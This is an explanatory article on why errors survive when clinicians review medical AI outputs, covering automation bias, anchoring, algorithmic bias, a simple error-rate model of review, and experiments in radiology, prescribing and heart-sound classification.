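# Why errors survive when clinicians oversee medical AI systems

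## How a clinician and an AI system come to share a decision

A clinical AI system is software that produces a diagnosis, a risk score, a recommendation or a draft text for use in a patient's care. Hospitals and clinics seldom let such software act by itself. A doctor, nurse or other member of staff first reads the output and can accept, change or reject it. This is usually called human oversight. For example, a radiologist might receive an AI report of a possible tumour, look at the scan and reject the finding.

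In a survey of nearly 1,200 physicians cited by Medical Economics (2026), about 66% reported using AI in 2024, up from 38% the year before. The same article reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, put AI diagnosis at the top of its list of concerns. Review by a clinician is meant to address that concern, and sometimes does. But reviewers also make mistakes, they often work from the same information as the software, and its output can sway them.

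### Three kinds of system

The best-established kind is the classifier, which assigns an image or recording to a category. Developers train it on many examples with known answers so that it learns the patterns that separate, say, mammograms with cancer from those without. *Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025), a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists lung cancer on chest X-rays, wrist fractures and diabetic damage to the retina among the things such systems can find. The same approach works on sound, such as recordings of heartbeats. Classifiers can flag problems that aren't there and miss ones that are. The National Academies' *Workshop Explores the Opportunity and Perils of Using AI in Medical Diagnosis* records one speaker's examples of software that labelled a bit of mucus in a lung as a blood clot and software that missed a brain haemorrhage.

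A second kind of system uses vital signs, laboratory results and other data to estimate the risk of an outcome such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AHRQ brief cites evidence that links sepsis prediction to a 9.5% reduction in hospital deaths among patients with sepsis-related stays, but this association doesn't show how much of the reduction was due to the software.

Large language models learn from text to predict the next word, which lets them answer questions and write. Clinics use them to turn recorded conversations into visit notes (a product called an "ambient digital scribe"), draft replies to patients, summarise records and suggest diagnoses. Their typical error is the hallucination, a statement that is false or has no support in the source. The AHRQ brief cites studies that found errors of some kind in 70% of scribes' notes and hallucinations in 6% of draft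 replies to patients. Those studies tested older models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

The reviewer's job is different for each of the three kinds. A radiologist can look at the same image as the classifier and form a view. A risk score is harder to check, because a clinician can't observe an 18% risk at the bedside and the software often gives no reasons. A page of fluent text may contain thirty separate claims, most of them right, and checking it properly means going back to the source for each one.

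### One patient's case, step by step

A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025) reviewed his records and reported the probable cause in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

Any such case begins with what the patient tells someone. This man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, and nothing suggests that he described his symptoms badly. In other cases, this step often fails. The National Academies' report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) gives the examples of patients with memory loss, children, and appointments too short for the patient to tell the whole story.

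Someone then writes the account into the record, alongside examination findings, test results and earlier colleagues' entries. A clinician can order the wrong test, a sample can have the wrong name on it, or a result can arrive without anyone acting on it. According to the National Academies, the laboratory analysis itself causes few testing errors; most occur before or after it.

Next, some of this becomes the input to an AI system, and people affect what goes in. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the necks of the same five patients with the same AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. This range is rough, since with five patients a single case changes an operator's figure considerably, but the angle and pressure of the probe clearly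 affected the images the software received. A false sentence in a patient's history can similarly make a language model's answer worse.

The software in the London case was Annie, an Anima Health product that reads a practice's incoming documents and suggests codes and a summary. Its output described chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed them to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and did not mention tonsillitis. The records also listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and the source document supposedly came from a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The hospital does not exist, and the man had neither the symptoms nor diabetes. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions, so the origin of the text remains unexplained.

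Matthew Noble, speaking for the health service, told Nolan that a medical summariser at the practice had reviewed this output, spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The detection rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong, doesn't measure whether the reviewer then gets rid of them. Noble called this a one-off human error. Another health service employee thought such errors "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. That seems the better reading, because anyone who corrects enough documents will eventually save the wrong one. How often that happens depends on how many bad summaries reach the reviewer, and Nolan's article gives no figure for it.

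The decision presumably followed from the diabetes entry. People with diabetes in Britain get a yearly eye check, so a record that lists the disease is enough to prompt an invitation. Perhaps no clinician thought about this patient.

By then the summary was part of his medical history, where the next reader could take it as fact. The error was found because a nurse taking a routine blood sample questioned the diagnosis and asked him about it. He could correct it because he knew something that had not come from the record. A second AI system reading that record would have lacked that knowledge, and so would a clinician who checked the system's output against the record and found that the two matched. A mistake that the software and the reviewer both make for the same reason is a shared error.

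Many patients' cases will pass through this chain more than once. The AHRQ brief describes a hypothetical 30-year-old man whose smartwatch alerts him to a possible irregular heartbeat. A chatbot advises him, his doctor answers his message with an AI-generated reply, an AI summary of his history flags that he used to smoke, and a scribe records the visit. Partly because of this information, the doctor recommends a CT scan, which another AI system reads. Biro and Salvador use the scenario to show what is already on the market. It also shows how much of what the doctor knows about a patient can come from earlier AI outputs. If the smoking history were false, the doctor could carefully review every later step and still rely on it.

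### How a reviewer goes wrong

Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition in which the automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a doctor shows automation bias if they accept the words "atrial fibrillation" printed at the top of a heart tracing without reading the tracing.

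Two kinds of mistake can follow. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as prescribing a dangerous combination of drugs when no warning appears.

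Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students in their final two years prescribe for written patient cases on a simulated system. Each case contained one drug that the patient should not have. With no alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases, which is the unassisted baseline. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, the same students missed the dangerous drug in 78% of cases. Only the 29-point increase over the baseline is attributable to the faulty alerts. The students also withheld the safe drug in 64% of these cases, against 7% with no alerts. They had a drug reference a click away and instructions to double-check every alert against it. They were not yet practising doctors, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a ward.

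Laziness does not fully explain this. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some people called up all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, evidently without weighing what they had looked at.

Anchoring is the tendency of the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgements, and it happens even without AI. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Their breathlessness could have come from the heart failure or from a blood clot in the lung. The triage nurse's note on the reason for the visit sometimes mentioned heart failure and sometimes only the breathlessness. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the study found that doctors tested for a clot in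 8.8% of visits where the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% where it did not. About the same share of both groups were found to have a clot within 30 days (1.2% and 1.1%). The mention of heart failure seems to have made doctors less likely to test for a clot, although it did not help predict who had one.

Nurses did not write those notes at random, though, and Ly and colleagues concede that patients may have described their symptoms to the doctor in the same terms they used with the nurse. Researchers also disagree about whether to call the effect anchoring. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that a cue that names a disease may do more than set a starting point. It can also suggest a hypothesis for which the doctor then gathers support, which is confirmation bias. Much research based on vignettes, the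 written patient cases used in experiments, cannot distinguish the two. A clinician reading an AI system's suggested diagnosis could be subject to either, as well as to automation bias.

### The other meaning of "bias"

These are all habits of human thought. Writers on AI also use "bias" for a fault in the software, so "bias in clinical AI" can mean either. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes systemic, statistical and human bias.

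Algorithmic bias is systematic error by an AI system that falls more heavily on some groups of patients or some kinds of case. The standard example comes from Obermeyer and colleagues, whose work *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* summarises. A widely used algorithm selected patients for extra help with managing their care, using the cost of their past treatment as a stand-in for how much care they needed. As a result, Black patients who were just as ill as white patients ranked lower. Even accurate cost figures would produce a wrong ranking, because unequal access to care had shaped those costs, as *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* notes.

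The group can also be defined by where patients are treated rather than by a social category. The AHRQ brief describes how a sepsis model could learn to rely on a patient's ward to predict sepsis if most of the sepsis cases in its training data came from intensive care. It might then score patients on general wards too low, whatever their blood pressure.

A clinician prone to automation bias will pass along an algorithmically biased score when reviewing it. Even an alert clinician will have trouble noticing the bias, because the pattern shows up across hundreds of patients and the clinician sees them one at a time.

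### From making a judgement to checking one

The National Academies describe diagnosis without AI as a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, forms several hypotheses, gathers more information, and narrows the list until one explanation fits. A clinician with an AI system may instead start with an explanation already on the screen. The AHRQ brief, by Biro and Salvador, describes this as a move "from decision-maker to AI reviewer", with the clinician as the "final filter" who accepts, rejects or revises the AI's output. The brief presents their views, not the agency's official position. Biro and Salvador compare the change to what happened to pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots turned flying into monitoring. Pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much, and saw their manual skills fade, until research, redesign and training brought these problems under some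 control.

People had decent reasons to expect the arrangement to be safe. As Rattan (2025) summarises in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, clinicians bring professional judgement, knowledge of the context, and accountability. They can see that the patient looks ill, or remember what happened last year. Two checks also sound better than one. The software only makes proposals, so in principle nothing happens to a patient without a person's agreement.

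All of this assumes that clinicians review well and consistently, and the AHRQ brief gives reasons to doubt that. When a system is nearly always right, clinicians stop expecting errors and pay less attention, so they can miss the rare wrong output. After seeing a plausible suggestion, they are less likely to think of diagnoses that are not obvious. People also remember what they wrote better than what they read, so a doctor who relies on a scribe may remember less of the visit and be less able to check the scribe's note.

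Clinicians also face a trade-off between saving time and catching errors. According to the AHRQ brief, those who trust the software too much save the most effort and catch the fewest mistakes. Those who fully check every output may lose the benefit that justified buying it. Hospitals often adopt these systems to relieve overworked staff, but automation bias is worst under time pressure and heavy workloads.

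Rattan argues that clinicians were already a leading source of diagnostic error before AI arrived, and that if the software keeps improving, reviewers may come to add more mistakes than they remove. Rattan does not think medicine has reached that point and still regards the clinician as essential. But a clinician does not help just by being present. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, lists what a reviewer needs to challenge an output: knowledge, authority, time, information and independence. European law now requires several of these. Independence is probably the hardest to provide, because the reviewer has usually seen the system's answer already and will check it against the same record the system used.

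## Theory: when a second check removes errors and when it does not

Three rates determine how many errors remain after a clinician reviews an AI system's output: the system's error rate, e; the reviewer's detection rate, d; and the wrong-override rate, f, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with an incorrect decision.

### The error rate after review

Assume for now that a reviewer who recognises an error always corrects it. A final decision can then be wrong in two ways. The output may have been wrong without the reviewer noticing, which happens in e(1 − d) of all cases. Or the output may have been right and the reviewer overturned it, which happens in (1 − e)f of all cases. The error rate after review is the sum of the two:

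e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the AI system's error rate would be e. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if the reviewer removes more errors, ed, than they add, (1 − e)f.

The table shows what happens when an imaginary reviewer checks 10,000 outputs from each of three AI systems. The reviewer catches 40% of wrong outputs and overrides 3% of correct ones.

| AI system's error rate | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs overturned | Error rate after review |
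|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 240 | 14.4% |
| 5% | 300 | 285 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 60 | 297 | 3.57% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but improves the results of the least accurate system and worsens those of the other two. When a system is more accurate, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to reject by mistake. The break-even point is an AI error rate of f/(d + f), which is about 7% for this reviewer. To break even on a system that errs 5% of the time, a reviewer must be 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer must be 99 times as likely.

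A reviewer who approves everything has a d and an f of zero, so the error rate stays at e, the same as with the AI system alone. Approving everything still takes the reviewer's time, and the hospital may wrongly believe that the review makes patients safer.

Wrong overrides get less attention than missed errors, but they can be common. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful with help from a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. By the formula, they must have overturned at least 16% of the model's correct answers, or 27% if they also caught all of its errors. People are bad at spotting lies, so radiologists reading scans should do better.

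A high detection rate also means little without f, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) reports that untrained people caught about 80% of the false matches that face recognition software made at its strictest setting. But their sensitivity, a score for how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, was only about 1. Under the usual definition of that score, a person with a sensitivity of 1 who catches 80% of false matches also rejects roughly four in ten true ones.

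A hospital also cannot determine d from a log of overrides. In the 5% row of the table, the reviewer rejects 200 wrong outputs and 285 correct ones, which together make up 4.85% of all outputs. A manager who knew that the software errs 5% of the time might take this override rate as evidence of nearly perfect detection, even though most of the overrides rejected correct outputs.

### What changes when the assumptions do

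The formula assumed that recognising an error is enough to correct it. The London case was an exception, because the summariser spotted the false diagnosis but saved it anyway. A more common exception is probably a reviewer who knows that an answer is wrong but doesn't know the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could see an AI model's suggestions while answering difficult, non-medical questions. When the model was wrong, 61% adopted its suggestion. Those who rejected it were right only 28.9% of the time.

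If c is the share of detected errors that the reviewer corrects, the reviewer removes edc errors rather than ed. Setting c to 28.9% in the 20% row of the table gives an error rate of 20.1% after review, so the whole benefit disappears. Clinicians should usually correct a larger share than that, because they can order a test or ask a colleague when they distrust a diagnosis. If the only possible answers are "normal" and "abnormal", rejecting the wrong one gives the right one. But c could be quite low for a rare disease that the clinician hasn't thought of.

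The formula also counts every error equally. If the errors a reviewer catches are missed cancers and the errors the reviewer adds mostly lead to unnecessary repeat scans, review could be worth having even though it increases the number of errors. In the 5% example, the reviewer removes 200 errors and adds 285, so review reduces total harm if the average removed error would have done more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the average added one. This is a good argument for keeping reviewers on accurate systems, but only where someone has checked which kinds of error they remove and add.

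Treating d as a fixed property of the reviewer is a further simplification. In the face recognition study, stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but people found the remaining ones harder to detect, presumably because the faces really did look alike. Detection rates also varied between algorithms with similar accuracy. A hospital that measures d for one version of a product therefore can't assume that the same value will hold for the next, even if the new version makes fewer errors.

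The reviewer's detection rate, d, may fall further when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling the volume of AI output in high-risk fields, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If d fell from 40% to 20% as the software improved, with f still at 3%, the break-even point would rise from 7% to 13%. Reviewers might also override very accurate software less often, which would lower f and partly offset this rise.

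The same paper points out that errors can increase even as the error rate falls, if volume grows enough. If an agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, it approves 50% more harmful ones. Similarly, a clinic whose software lets it read three times as many scans could harm more patients even if each reading became more reliable.

At some level of accuracy it makes sense to stop reviewing, but showing that a system has reached that level takes a lot of checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models how people review AI drafts, suggests that about 3/q audits with no errors found are enough to show that the error rate is below an acceptable level q. In its own test, a language model wrote 140 briefs without a natural error, which puts the error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. For a limit of 0.1%, a hospital would need about 3,000 clean audits. The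 auditors would have to be considerably better than ordinary reviewers, because an auditor who misses 60% of errors will record most faulty outputs as clean.

### Two checkers and one false record

People often justify a double check by multiplying error rates. If the AI system and the clinician each err in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, both err in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of cases. Independence means that the clinician is just as likely to err when the AI system is wrong as when it is right.

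Now suppose that half of each checker's errors come from the same false input, such as a diagnosis that the patient never had. In 5% of cases the input is false and both checkers err. In the other 95%, each checker errs about 5.3% of the time, which brings its total error rate to 10%. These other errors are independent, so they coincide in less than 0.3% of all cases. In total, both checkers err in about 5.3% of cases, more than five times the rate for fully independent checkers, although each is as accurate as before.

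More troublingly, the false input makes agreement much weaker evidence that the answer is right, since it leads both checkers to the same conclusion. When a question has only two possible answers, two checkers who are both wrong must agree. Independent checkers then agree in 82% of cases, and their shared answer is wrong in 1.2% of those. With the false input, the checkers agree in about 91% of cases and are wrong in 5.8% of those. A hospital that watched only the agreement rate would see it rise and might conclude that the software was working well.

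Errors with a common source lower the reviewer's detection rate, d. When the AI system is wrong, a clinician working alone gets the right answer in 90% of cases if the clinician's errors are independent of the system's, but in about 47% if half the errors have a common source. The 47% is an average over two groups of errors. The clinician catches nearly all of those that arise in the software itself and none of those that come from the false record. A test in which researchers insert software errors into otherwise accurate records would measure only how often clinicians catch the software's own errors, and would give a d of about 95%.

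The 50% share is hypothetical, and the real share will depend on the task. A radiologist who reads the same blurred image as a classifier can ask for another image. A doctor who reviews an AI summary of a record written by other people may have no other source available.

The calculation also depends on each checker working separately, but a clinician usually sees the AI system's answer first. Anchoring and automation bias then create a second link between their errors. Cognitive forcing, which makes the clinician commit to an answer before seeing the AI system's, could weaken this second link, but a clinician who relies on a false record will still be wrong. Only information from another source, such as the nurse's question in the London case, can correct that error.

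### Two standards of success

So far, this section has compared the clinician and AI system together only with the system alone. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two standards for successful human oversight. One is that the clinician and the system together do better than the system alone. The other is that they do no worse than the clinician would unassisted.

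A clinician working with AI can make fewer errors than one of the two would alone but more than the other. Suppose the imaginary reviewer from the table errs in 10% of cases when working without AI. With the system that errs in 20% of cases, the pair errs in 14.4%, fewer than the software but more than the clinician alone. With the system that errs in 5%, the pair errs in 5.85%, fewer than the clinician alone but more than the software. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment on heart sounds, participants did worse than the system while it was accurate. After it deteriorated, they did better than the system but worse than without assistance.

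The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues provides measured rates for a rough calculation with the formula. The students missed 8% of dangerous drugs despite correct alerts (f), caught 22% of those the software failed to flag (d), and had an error rate of 49% without the software. If those rates held however often the software failed, students using it would make fewer errors than the software alone only if it failed in more than about 27% of cases, and fewer than students working without it only if it failed in less than about 59%.

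This calculation leaves out the safe drugs that students withheld because of false alerts, and the rates would surely shift if the software failed more or less often. But it shows why software can help even when it causes automation bias. Students who follow bad alerts can still miss fewer dangerous drugs overall if bad alerts are uncommon.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to buy software should compare clinician and software together with the unassisted clinician, because it now relies on unassisted clinicians. If it already uses the software and wants to know whether review is worth the staff time, it should compare the pair with the software alone. The claim that review is a safeguard seems to require that the pair do better than the software alone. Doing better than only the unassisted clinician is weak support for that claim, since the improvement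 may come entirely from the software.

The unassisted baseline can also fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. If clinicians lose skill, a clinician working with AI can more easily match the baseline without performing any better. The baseline should therefore come from clinicians who have kept their skills, or from measurements made before the software was introduced.

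### Why reviewers miss errors

Research on low detection rates developed along two lines, one on complacency (too little monitoring of an automated system) and the other on automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that they overlap, with attention central to each.

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to limited attention. When someone has several tasks, the manual ones compete for attention with the automated one, which usually seems to need it least. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Adding a second reviewer may therefore not solve the problem.

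But divided attention can't fully explain automation bias. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the later evidence and found the bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. In the prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues found that neither interruptions nor more complex cases changed how much automation bias occurred. Reducing interruptions may therefore help less than the attention theory predicts. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the mental load of the decision itself matters, but they caution that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control.

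Errors may also survive because correcting them takes effort, and the evidence for this is fairly direct. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. The task was not medical, but a clinician faces a similar choice when accepting a draft takes one click and showing that it is wrong means opening three old letters.

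Reviewers also catch fewer errors for the same amount of reading as software improves. At an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 40%, a reviewer reads an average of 50 outputs for every error caught. If the error rate drops to 0.5% and the detection rate stays the same, that rises to 500. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an economic analysis by Bastani and Cachon which shows that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. In the model in *Counting the Bandages*, a reviewer who overrates the system that wrote a draft checks less and lets more errors through. Both results are derived from assumptions about a person's incentives, so they explain why vigilance might fall but don't measure how far it falls on a ward.

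The experiment in *Counting the Bandages* shows how a reviewer can miss an error, though its reviewer was a language model. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the mistake. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews in which it never looked up such a line. If people behaved the same way, getting them to check the evidence would almost solve the problem, but some follow wrong advice even with the right information in front of them.

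In medicine, the feedback that should correct a reviewer's excessive trust often arrives late or never. A doctor who accepts a wrong discharge summary may not see that patient again, so the summary seems fine and becomes one more reason to trust the next one. A doctor who wrongly overrides the system can likewise believe they caught an error. Bengio and colleagues report that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so a few good weeks at the start could set a level of trust that nothing afterwards corrects. How much missing feedback lowers the detection rate in clinics is still mostly inferred.

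*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) is the usual starting point for measured effects in health care. This systematic review screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, from health care and other fields. Its pooled estimate was that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians would get 20% of cases wrong by themselves, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. The size of the effect varies between studies, and in the prescribing experiment the increase was about 59%.

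Goddard's thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes studies that recorded clinicians' answers before and after they used a decision aid. In 6% to 11% of cases, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Even so, clinicians often did better overall with the aids than without them. In a study by Friedman, they changed a wrong diagnosis to the correct one in 12% of cases and did the reverse in 6%. In one by Westbrook, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% went from right to wrong.

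Goddard acknowledges in the thesis that this evidence was thin. Few studies were designed to test the effect of wrong advice, and many reported it only incidentally. They rarely stated how accurate the decision aid was, so readers usually cannot fill in e and work out whether its users did better than the aid would have done alone. Results on the causes were also mixed. Higher workload seemed to increase reliance in some studies, but in one experiment harder trials made people inspect the data more closely and perform better. Less experienced users tended to be more easily misled and also to gain the most from the aid.

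A wrong decision also doesn't reveal what the reviewer was thinking. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that researchers often blame errors on "complacency" because it seems the natural explanation, when the same errors could come from more complicated reasoning under uncertainty. For example, a doctor who can't interpret a faint shadow on a scan and knows that the software is usually right may follow it after careful thought. That doctor will sometimes be wrong, and telling them to pay more attention won't help.

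Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They also note that there is little long-term research and that independent researchers rarely get data on real use. There is therefore good evidence that the effect exists, but no general value of d to put into the formula. Anyone who wants a value for a particular system and group of clinicians has to measure it.

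## Experiments with wrong classifications of images, sounds and patients

Good software produces few wrong outputs, so to measure how often clinicians detect them, most researchers show clinicians deliberately wrong outputs. They then compare the clinicians' answers with those they give when the output is correct or when they have no AI. Only the comparison with no AI isolates the harm done by wrong outputs. The comparison with correct outputs gives a larger number because it also includes the benefit of correct advice.

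### Two experiments from 2023

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

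Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81% and 25% correctly, and inexperienced ones 80% and 20%. The three groups were about equally accurate with correct suggestions, so experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much of the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists came from the harm of wrong suggestions and how much from the benefit of correct ones.

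Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. Such errors tend to cause needless tests rather than missed cancers. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* adds that these radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, beliefs that would make following the AI a sensible choice.

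*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include an unassisted baseline. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers could be due to chance. Wrong AI classifications did affect the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

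AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. They also looked at fewer points on those images, and for less time. This fits the attention theory of automation bias, at least for errors of omission.

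The other 2023 experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), used whole patient cases. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they assessed the first two vignettes without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73%. They then assessed six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

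Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a systematically biased one. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis*, describes one of the biases. The model always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, but gave the standard model's predictions for the other two diseases. A clinician who saw three such patients would have been unlikely to work out the rule.

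The standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over the baseline, as Healthcare Dive reported, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. The gap between good and bad advice was therefore 14.2 points, far smaller than the 60-point gap in Dratsch and colleagues' result. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had a patient's history and test results to compare with the prediction, and only one prediction in three was biased.

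Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. In principle, this can expose a model that relies on an irrelevant part of the image. With the standard model, clinicians gained 4.4 points over the baseline if they saw explanations and 2.9 if they did not. With the biased model, explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant. To benefit, a clinician would have had to notice that the marked region was irrelevant, stop trusting the prediction and then make the right diagnosis without it.

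*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which explanations also added little. The surgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It rose to 88.5% when explanations were added, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

### A system that deteriorates

The errors in both 2023 experiments came at a set rate. A system in a hospital might instead work well for months and then deteriorate, perhaps because of a technical fault or a change in the patients. Schlicker and colleagues' experiment on heart sounds tested whether clinicians would notice such a decline.

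The researchers call their 48 participants physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students, 40% were doctors in training and 23% were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

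Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half worked under cognitive forcing, which meant they classified the recording and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Their initial answers also served as that group's unassisted baseline.

Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and was below the unassisted baseline from the second block onwards. The forced group's unassisted answers did not get significantly worse over the same blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the drop. The mismatched pictures probably didn't cause the low score in the last block either, because the forced group saw the same mismatch when they gave their first answers. But Schlicker and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's failure.

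Since the AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, the 58% is also the share of wrong outputs that participants rejected. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants were right 81% of the time, so by the formula in the previous section they also rejected at least 9% of its correct outputs, or 21% if they caught all of its errors.

Few participants realised that the system was failing. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned a decline in reliability unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did so when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though its last ten answers were all wrong. In the forced group, participants' confidence in their own unassisted answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues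 tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with the AI may have concluded that they were the ones getting worse.

Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, the forced group got 52% right and the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%. This is weak evidence that forcing does harm, because each group had 24 people and their scores varied widely, which puts the margin of error on the 13-point gap at about 14 points either way. More surprisingly, the forced group's first answers must have contradicted the AI on more than half of the last ten recordings, and participants then abandoned many of those correct answers.

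The claim of 96% accuracy probably contributed. If a system is right 96% of the time, a doctor who disagrees with it about a faint murmur should usually defer to it. The wording of such claims can also matter. In an experiment in which people sorted images of cells, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* compares people who were told that the AI was "20% wrong" with others who were told, equivalently, that it was "80% correct". In the first phase, on images for which the AI gave bad advice, the "20% wrong" group made errors 13% of the time, the "80% correct" group 20%, and people given no information about the AI's accuracy 29%.

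### Wrong labels with the outcomes in view

Schlicker and colleagues' participants did not learn after each recording whether they had been right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would correct a faulty system if they saw what happened to their patients. Its two experiments together included 223 people on an online survey platform who said they worked as doctors. They reported an average of 13 years of experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second.

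Each participant saw 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. These labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

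In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, 70% of both groups recovered, so the correct rating was 0.

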